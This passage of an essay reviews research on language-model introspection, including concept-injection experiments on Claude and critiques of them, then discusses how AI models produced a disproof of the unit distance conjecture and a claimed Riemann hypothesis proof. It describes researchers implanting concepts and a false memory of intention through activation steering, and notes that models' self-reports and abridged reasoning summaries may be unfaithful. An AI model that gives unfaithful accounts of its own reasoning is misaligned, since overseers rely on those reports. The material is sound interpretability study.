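Comșa and Shanahan contrast this with a question about temperature, the setting for randomness. Gemini could not read the setting directly. When the temperature was low, it described its recent replies as consistent and unsurprising, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. When the temperature was high, it did not answer the same question accurately. Comșa and Shanahan accept that a successful estimate is a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text affected the estimate. But anyone else could have made the same estimate from the same text.

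Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard with four criteria, including accuracy and grounding. A model's description of itself is accurate if it is true, which rules out the claim to have "carried the 1". It is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did. A model that has learned to call itself a transformer gives an accurate description that isn't grounded.

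The third criterion, internality, requires the influence to run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. This excludes Gemini's estimate of its temperature. Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state before it reports it. If a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then asks what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely. The answer would be true, grounded and internal, but the network may not have represented that it was thinking about love until the sentence was finished.

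### Planting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested these criteria by adding patterns for known concepts to Claude's activations. To get a pattern for the word "dust", for example, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to tell him about dust, and subtracted the average for other words. He added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt, in which he explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

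A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought before writing the word for it, and then identified the thought correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word might have noticed the concept by reading its own output. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought.

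The injections could have produced some of these results just by making the model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a concept as an excuse to mention the planted word. To remove this possible incentive, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

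In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm, although "ocean" was the injected concept. The injected pattern had affected its words, but Claude did not report it correctly. When the prompt did not mention injection and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept. Claude's descriptions of how an injected thought felt may be embellishments, and Lindsey does not claim otherwise.

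Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He made Claude appear to have answered with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally called the answer an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the answer as intended. This suggests that Claude was checking the word against its earlier activations. The people who defended the wrong photograph seem not to have made a comparable check. The result also means that a researcher can give Claude a false memory of an intention.

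Lindsey acknowledges that he has not directly shown metacognitive representation, but he argues that the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence for it. In his view, a tendency to say "dust" does not by itself lead a model to answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", because the model must first register that something is out of place.

### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

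Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense. By their standard, a model's report must depend on privileged access, meaning information about the model's states that an outsider could not get from the input. The report must also come from second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations, such as that an answer was a guess. A network that judges the mood of a film review uses its activations, but nobody would call that introspection.

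Part of their critique concerns an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who gave language models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label based on the model's own activations for that sentence. After seeing labelled examples, a model could predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like knowledge of its own states.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. These classifiers predicted one kind of label at least as well as the model did, so the task didn't require access to later activations. Another kind of label came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations. When the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing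 the more common label.

The comparison with the classifiers weakens the case for privileged access more than the failure on an arbitrary direction does. If someone can work out the answer from the sentence alone, a model's correct answer is no evidence of privileged access. That failure shows only that a model can't report every property of its activations, and people can't report most of what happens in their brains either.

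Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem because the input doesn't reveal the injection. Singh and colleagues object that all his injected trials were also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations directly. A model that can recognise an injection should not report one in this condition.

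Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. The open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials and a fair number of correct detections. But both often described the gaslight trials as injections. When a third answer was offered, that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen-3 strongly favored the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced the original effect and also failed when given three choices. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

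This is good evidence that a model can succeed with two choices without recognising an injection as such, but it does not show that Claude would make the same mistake. Claude also had to name the concept, which a general sense of oddness would not enable it to do. However, detecting and naming might be separate steps. The sense of oddness could produce "yes", and the injected pattern could then make "dust" the most likely word when Claude came to name the concept.

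Singh and colleagues say that better discrimination would not satisfy them either. A network that followed a rule to output "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size could be highly accurate without representing anything about its own thoughts. They conclude that researchers need evidence from inside the network as well as better questions.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open models could locate an injected concept. The researchers gave each model a text with ten labelled positions and either injected a concept at one position or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer. Qwen3-4B found the right position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, averaged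 over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten would give 10%.

These figures come from concepts the researchers chose because the models located them well. False alarms also varied a lot with the labels. When the digits were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. Still, random patterns of the same size as the concepts did not produce correct locations, so the models were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance.

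Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When the researchers injected a concept at one position and directed the router heads' attention to another, the models most often named the second position.

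The study therefore shows how a model's report can depend on an internal change even when the text stays the same. Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report is grounded, internal, and more than a translation of the change into words. Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define "introspection". Both sides could accept the circuit and still disagree about whether any part of it represents a thought as a thought.

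### Reporting preferences

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without giving the response. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, even when those models had been trained to predict that same behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

A model could predict a property of its own response by working out the response internally and then reporting that property. For example, to predict whether its answer to 36 + 59 would be odd, it could calculate 95 and say "odd". The prediction would be correct but would not show how the model got 95. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could make predictions this way.

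Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked about something closer to the reasons for a decision. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. The model might be Macbeth buying a flat, for instance, and have to choose between two that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and preferred the option with the higher score:

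score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the attributes on a common scale and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The model saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. The weights were random, so common sense could not help the model guess them; Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate how heavily it actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, gave reports that correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

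Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training also improved reports about new characters, for whom the models used preferences that nobody had deliberately taught them. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, although other studies have found people much less accurate.

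These are the strongest results in favour of models' self-reports, because the models reported numbers they had never seen and could not look back at their own choices. But Plunkett and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the models introspected. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they might also have learned to describe his tastes. They could then report those tastes without examining how they made any decision.

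Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network to distinguish these possibilities. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices and compared two training stages. At the earlier stage, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By the later stage, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Accurate reporting therefore emerged well after accurate choosing, without any training on reports.

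The change seems to involve where the network stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed, layer by layer, what the model had learned, choices and reports both changed five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. They suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. In a smaller model that normally reported badly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports markedly more accurate.

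They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For every part of what a model had learned, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared the two patterns of contributions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

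To check this, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of what the training had added. This is good evidence that, in these models, reports and choices draw on some of the same stored information. But the two groups' results overlap, so the measure can't reliably show whether a single model reports accurately.

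The reports are grounded in the sense that they draw on information that also drives the choices, but this doesn't mean that the network observes itself choosing. Someone with a shopping list can buy what is on it and read it aloud, and changing the list would change both. Reading it aloud would tell a listener what she plans to buy, but not how she finds the items in the shop.

### States, preferences and steps

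A model that detects an injected concept is reporting a state, and a model that says how much weight it gives to ceiling height is reporting a stable preference. To describe the method it used to get 95, a model must report a sequence of steps. It could be good at the first two kinds of report and still be unable to give the third.

Even a perfectly accurate report of the weights leaves the method open. Suppose that Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of 50. One flat scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for height, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.8. A model could work out a total for each flat and compare them:

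(80 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.2) − (80 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.8) = 82 − 72 = 10

Or it could compare the flats one attribute at a time and add up the differences:

80 × (0.9 − 0.4) + 50 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 40 − 30 = 10

Both methods choose the first flat, and they always agree. But one produces intermediate results of 82 and 72, and the other produces 40 and −30. Plunkett and colleagues asked for the weights, which are the same in both methods. An accurate answer about the weights therefore describes, in Marr's terms, what the model computes but not the steps it uses.

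*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) comes closer to testing models' reports about their steps. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B completed phrases such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a similar phrase about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results. On new cases, the copy's full prediction was correct 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a Llama model given the same training and 5% for Qwen without it.

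Predictions like these do give information about the method, since someone who knew the effect of every such replacement would know a lot about which intermediate results the model uses. If Claude could predict that replacing the lookup for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 would change 1995 to 1998, it would be reporting something true about how it calculates dates. But each prediction concerns a single change, and the trained copy never had to put the steps in order or state what operation connects them.

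Closely related models can also share a model's advantage in explaining itself. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, models learned to describe what activates particular features of Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while Qwen3-8B did worse. Li and colleagues think similar activations explain this. A model may therefore interpret its own activations well mainly because it can read their format, which a close relative can also read.

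Models can learn to report other facts about a forward pass. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) worked mainly with a model whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. He trained it to say which expert the router had ranked highest for a given word. He also asked for the earliest layer from which the model's final prediction remained its top-ranked one. Models learned most of these tasks, but they did not learn to report how much of the routing weight went to the top expert.

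The question about layers comes closest to describing a process, since it concerns when a prediction settled. But "layer 17" doesn't describe a method, just as "after twenty seconds" doesn't describe how a pupil solved a problem. Geiping compares his topic to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, to distinguish it from introspection. People can know where their arm is without knowing how their muscles moved it, and others can check its position, just as they can check the choice of expert.

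Training models on reports about their steps would require a standard for a correct report, and an easy standard may reward the wrong thing. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to a recent Anthropic tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. One copy of a model describes an activation in English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a successful rebuild. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough to identify the activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For 36 + 59, a description that mentioned carrying might still help to identify an activation that occurs when Claude adds numbers ending in 6 and 9.

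Besides rebuilding, Anthropic's researchers tested whether editing a description changed Claude's output. In one example, when Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they edited the description to say "mouse", converted the edit into a change in the activations, and got Claude to end on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but point out that the tests don't establish what kind of state is involved. Like the injection experiments, this example concerns what Claude was about to write, not the steps it took to find a rhyme.

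Of these studies, only the exchange about 36 + 59 compares a model's account of its steps, given after the answer, with a trace of the calculation. The test is very direct, but it covers only one sum, one wording and one small model that had no training in reporting its methods. Li and colleagues showed that training can greatly improve reports about what happens inside a network, so Claude's failure is weak evidence about what a model could learn to report.

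Some of the MIT researchers' shuffle-tracking networks combined neighbouring moves, while others first worked out whether the shuffle was odd or even. This difference suggests a better experiment. Researchers could train language models to solve the same problems by different methods, confirm the methods with interventions, and ask each model to describe its own. The problem and a correct answer would not be enough to tell which description was right. If the researchers then changed a model's method, its description should change too.

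Tests of models' accounts would need to include methods absent from any training on reports. Otherwise a model could learn to attach the label "combines moves" to one pattern of activations and "odd or even" to another, much as a probe does, and repeat the explanation that goes with the label.

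## Whose techniques are in a model's proof

Mathematicians can compare the techniques in a model's proof with the published literature, without relying on the model's account of its own methods. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, did this for the OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Their paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, presents a simpler version of the proof, traces its main ideas to earlier work, and includes each mathematician's reflections on what the model did.

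### From a square grid to many dimensions

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. With a spacing of 1/5, two points are exactly 1 apart if one is three steps across and four steps up from the other, because

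√(3² + 4²) / 5 = 1

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* counts 12 neighbours at distance 1 for each point in this grid, which has a spacing of 1/5, compared with 4 in the original grid. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². But these neighbours are more grid steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid. In a grid of 16 by 16 points, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs of points at distance 1, and a spacing of 1/√65 gives 912.

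With a well-chosen spacing for each size of grid, the number of pairs is at least

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The model's arrangements do, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many values of n. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, refined the argument to show that δ can be 0.014. The best proven upper limit is about n^(4/3), so the exact answer is still unknown.

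Treating points as numbers shows where the extra pairs come from. The point a steps across and b steps up becomes a + bi, called a Gaussian integer, where i is the square root of −1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1, so adding it to any number moves that number a distance of exactly 1. The more numbers there are with absolute value 1, the more neighbours each point has at that distance.

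They come from factorising primes. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Dividing a factor by its mirror image always gives a number of absolute value 1:

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

Someone can also combine a factor of 5 with either factor of 13:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

These are the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of squares. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of neighbours, so 65 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But each prime also makes the spacing finer and requires a much larger grid, which is why Erdős's gain is so small.

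The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions by adding roots of equations, such as i or √5, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. Adding √5 raises the degree to 4, and a prime can then split further. For example, 101 equals both (10 + i)(10 − i) and (11 + 2√5)(11 − 2√5), and in the larger field it splits into four factors, which form two mirror-image pairs. In suitable fields of degree 2f, the prime 101 gives f pairs to choose from.

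The whole numbers of such a field, called algebraic integers, don't form a grid in the plane, because some of them, such as the powers of √5 − 2 (about 0.24), get arbitrarily close to 0. But √5 and −√5 solve the same equation, so every number has a second version with the sign of √5 reversed. For √5 − 2, the second version is about −4.24, and its powers grow in size. If we use both versions as coordinates, the algebraic integers again form a regular grid, in a space with more dimensions.

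A field of degree 2f gives a grid whose points have f complex coordinates. In the fields that the proof uses, a number with absolute value 1 in one version has absolute value 1 in every version, so adding it to a point moves each coordinate by exactly 1. The construction takes all the grid points inside a bounded window and keeps one coordinate of each. A complex coordinate is a point in the plane, and pairs of grid points that differed by a number of absolute value 1 are still exactly 1 apart. When f is 1 and the field is the Gaussian field, this construction gives Erdős's grid.

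The advantage lies in how the numbers grow with f. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of pairs by 110. The exponent is then

log(110^f) / log(100^f) = log 110 / log 100 ≈ 1.02

The f cancels, so the exponent stays at 1.02 however many points there are. With few points, the construction can do worse than a square grid. Understanding AI gives a similar arrangement of 1,345 points with 5,916 pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

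### What the model inherited

Two things could spoil this advantage. As the degree grows, the grid usually becomes sparser, so fewer points fit in the window. And in many fields, prime factors exist only as "ideals", which stand in for numbers the field may not have, so some choices of factors don't lead to a number.

The solution to the sparseness problem dates from 1964, when Golod and Shafarevich showed how to obtain infinite towers of fields. Each field in such a tower contains the one before, and a measure of sparseness stays below a fixed limit r while the degree grows without bound.

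For the missing numbers, the proof uses an idea that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. The ideals of a field fall into a limited number of classes, h, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. If each of the f pairs of factors allows k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations, and at least

(k + 1)^f / h

of them must share a class. In the tower, h is at most r^(2f), so a large enough k gives as many numbers of absolute value 1 as the proof needs. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had needed only one number, and the size of its denominator mattered to them. The new proof needs a great many, whose denominators can be any size below a fixed limit.

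Some primes must also split completely at every stage of the tower. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna showed in 2021 how to build towers with infinitely many such primes, and the model used a weaker version of their argument. Other mathematicians had used such towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings.

Alon and colleagues name the decision to let the degree grow without limit as a novel ingredient. High-dimensional grids are natural to try for codes and sphere packings, which involve many dimensions from the start, but the unit distance problem is about points in a plane.

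Sawin explains why someone who generalised Erdős's grid in the obvious way, by replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed field and letting the window grow, would probably have given up. The leading terms then give exactly Erdős's bound, whatever the degree of the field. The bound improves only when the window stays fixed and the degree grows. Someone who tried degree 4 and then degree 6 in the obvious way would see no improvement and no reason to try larger degrees.

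Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He says that increasing the degree occurred to him but is "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. So a person had already thought of the ingredient that the paper calls novel, though he did not pursue it. He also lists choices that the idea leaves open, such as how large the primes and the window should be and how much splitting to require, and much of what was new in the proof was a set of such choices that worked together.

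This mostly fits Gangloff's thesis that models find witnesses by recombining existing moves. It also suggests that recombining "existing moves" can include combining them in ways that experts who knew the moves had good reasons to avoid.

### How far the route resembles a person's

Arul Shankar, a number theorist, calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. He describes two changes of perspective in it. One is to fix the primes and vary the field, which number theorists often do when they count fields with a given property. The other, much less common, is to vary the field along an infinite tower. He is judging the finished argument, which could look human however the model found it.

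Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He thinks that finding the proof would have taken a good mathematician who spent a lot of time on the problem, tried seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, thought other number fields worth exploring at length, and knew enough about infinite towers to recognise that existing theory could complete the argument. Each condition is unusual, and few people would meet them all. In his view, the model succeeded by combining very broad knowledge with more patience than people have.

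Melanie Matchett Wood suspects the difference was mainly one of attention. She believes if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to do so. If she is right, people could have carried out every part of this method. Her claim can no longer be tested, because the experts now know the answer.

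Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, proposes a way of measuring how hard a proof is to find. He imagines giving an expert hints until the expert can reconstruct the proof. If the hints contain k bits of information and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences of bits. Ten bits replace a search through 1,024 possibilities, and 20 bits replace one through about a million.

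Gowers's first hint for the unit distance proof is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, which is to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first hint is. Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a related Erdős problem, on how few different distances n points can have. Gowers guesses that the list for their proof would be quite a bit longer, because the proof connected the problem to unexpected tools.

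Gowers calls this wild speculation, but some evidence supports it. According to Understanding AI, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the already publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. This suggests that the less capable model already had the necessary techniques and mainly lacked a direction. OpenAI's internal model needed no hint, but even with the largest token budget it succeeded in only about half its attempts.

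Daniel Litt says that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from running models on whole lists of problems. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this was one it solved. Wood adds that the result doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs and been wrong. Anyone who compares this success with 80 years of human failure on the same problem should allow for the fact that the problem was singled out because the model solved it.

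### What the published reasoning adds

Several of these comparisons rest on the model's written reasoning. Shankar reports that the model spent most of that reasoning looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. The crucial idea appears in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", and from there the model worked methodically towards the proof.

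Alon and colleagues quote a passage that is directly relevant to the novel ingredient. According to the passage, the best arrangements of points can always be described with algebraic numbers, possibly of enormous degree. This is followed by the suggestion that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields "deserve a closer look".

Sawin describes a person who starts from Erdős's grid, generalises it one field at a time, and finds no benefit. The reasoning in the quoted passage instead starts with what an ideal arrangement might look like, and from there high degree looks promising from the outset. Mathematicians reason this way too, and Noga Alon had remarked that problems like this one are closely connected to number theory. But if this reasoning guided the search, it would explain why the model pursued fields of high degree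 despite the dead end that Sawin describes.

The passage is weaker evidence than a mathematician's notebook would be, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, which it calls "abridged". An editor who knows how a search ended will tend to cut the thoughts that didn't lead there. The summary could make the search seem more purposeful than it was, and estimating how the model divided its time would require the original. The proof was also edited. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

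The original reasoning might still be unfaithful, as discussed earlier. Because this problem was hard, later steps are more likely to have depended on the text, but Gowers suspects that a lot of further thought may lie behind each written step. OpenAI could test how much a passage mattered by removing it, preventing the model from writing it again, and restarting the search many times. If removing the passage cut the success rate from 50% to 20%, about 40 runs with it and 40 without it would usually be enough to show the difference.

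The proof's unnecessary complications may reveal more about how the model worked than its quoted thoughts do. Every correct version of the argument needs fields of growing degree, so their presence reveals little. But the model also made unnecessary choices. It used many ordinary primes and took each factor at most once, so it had to balance the number of primes against the sparseness of the grid. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that one prime is enough if its factors can appear many times. Alternatively, the theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna provides arbitrarily many primes, which also removes the need for a balance. The model also built its towers in steps of degree 3, although steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write down. The reason is unclear, but the model mentioned possible "nuisances" with steps of degree 2 in one line of its reasoning.

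These complications suggest that the model did not copy a finished argument from its training text, since an expert writing one would probably have chosen the simpler tools. They also suggest that it did not look up the strongest available theorem. Victor Wang thinks the model's written reasoning indicates that it probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which is consistent with the complications if it used their approach but missed their best result. The line about "nuisances" at least connects the written reasoning to an odd feature of the proof. But none of this distinguishes the model from a person, because mathematicians' first drafts are often needlessly complicated too.

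### The Riemann hypothesis as code

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 is much harder to trace. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Bernhard Riemann discovered that the irregular pattern of the primes is tied to the zeta function. His hypothesis says that the zeros of this function, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any point stays close to a simple estimate.

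Alpöge published a four-page announcement and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had accepted every step, so the theorem is secure. The checks did not explain the proof's new ideas, and the communities said they looked forward to work that would explain them.

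A proof checker does not record why anyone chose a line, how many other attempts failed, or which of a million intermediate results contains the main idea. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the code filled more than 175,000 files, and only one contained comments. The final argument used 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Most of the proof's lines are therefore preparation, and much of that is mathematics people already knew. But a new idea may take up very few lines, so the 6.6% does not measure how much of the proof is new.

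Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything that the final theorem did not use, but this would have removed at most about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the rewrite proves the same five theorems and passed all his checks. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary, even though the final theorem used nearly all of it. The checker accepts both versions, so its approval can't show which one is closer to how Alpöge and Claude found the proof.

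The code for a proof may contain a different argument from the written version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. A reader who identified the techniques in the written proof would therefore not be describing the argument that the computer checked.

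### What is known about how the Riemann proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof in three parts. The hard part gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes that holds across long ranges of numbers. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the sums would have to exceed this limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

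For the hard part, Alpöge names an ancestor. Sergei Stepanov had found a new way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Arguments of this kind use a polynomial that is zero at every solution of an equation. If a polynomial of degree D has N zeros and each of them counts m times, then

N ≤ D/m

so a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but at most 10 if each counts ten times. The number of times a zero counts is its multiplicity, and high multiplicity is what makes the limit strong.

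The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge says the proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another (announcement quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Each lift plays the part of one more unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts if X is a million. Alpöge says this suggestion is the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

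The theta lifts belong to a large body of human work. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that on a very early analysis the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to highly symmetric functions. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the number theory of the last 50 years in the proof. Marcus remarked that he had heard of no new techniques, but Alpöge describes some of the ideas as new, and nobody has yet explained the whole argument well enough to settle the matter.

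Alpöge's own part was substantial. He says he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. So a human supplied at least some of the strategy, and Claude supplied much of the technical execution and at least one striking idea.

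This division of labour comes mainly from Alpöge's account. He says that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and that for those parts he is paraphrasing summaries Claude wrote. Claude also compiled the timeline of their work, so the history of the discovery is partly the model's own report, though it could be checked against logs of the conversations. Alpöge also admits that he may have introduced some strange and inefficient choices, so an oddity in the proof doesn't show which of them worked on that part.

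The timeline also makes it harder to say where the techniques came from. According to Mowshowitz, it begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced, which was related to Stepanov's method. If so, Alpöge and Claude got one of their starting ideas from a rival company's AI, which had built on Stepanov's method.

### Credit for tools, assembly and explanation

Understanding AI argues that the unit distance proof cleverly applied existing ideas but introduced no new techniques. The same is true of much human mathematics, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to give a model little credit. Erdős is credited with his bounds on the problem, even though the lower bound relied on Jacobi's theorem about sums of two squares and the upper bound used an argument from graph theory.

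Combining known techniques can itself be a discovery. The simplest version of the new proof needs little more than the towers, which were in print by 1964, and the argument about classes, which was in print by 2007. Both were available to anyone for almost 20 years, but nobody combined them. Wood claims that experts would have done so if they had looked. That is a reason to give less credit for difficulty, but not to credit the combination to Golod, Shafarevich, Ellenberg or Venkatesh, who had not connected their work to this problem.

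Mathematicians deserve credit for the tools a model uses. Wood complains that OpenAI's paper does not properly reference closely related ideas. Lance Fortnow thinks the paper has a healthy list of references, but a long list can still omit the most relevant work. Wood says that if a person had left out such sources, readers would assume the person didn't know them and had found the ideas independently. Readers can't assume this of a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of them. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI to use their papers for headline results that might also make a company money. A citation would acknowledge their contribution, but it would not settle his question about whether they would have agreed to this use.

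Credit for assembling the tools is harder to assign, because a model can do only some of what an author does. David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. OpenAI now signs results with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Gowers thinks no human should be credited with the unit distance solution, even though it used highly non-trivial human mathematics.

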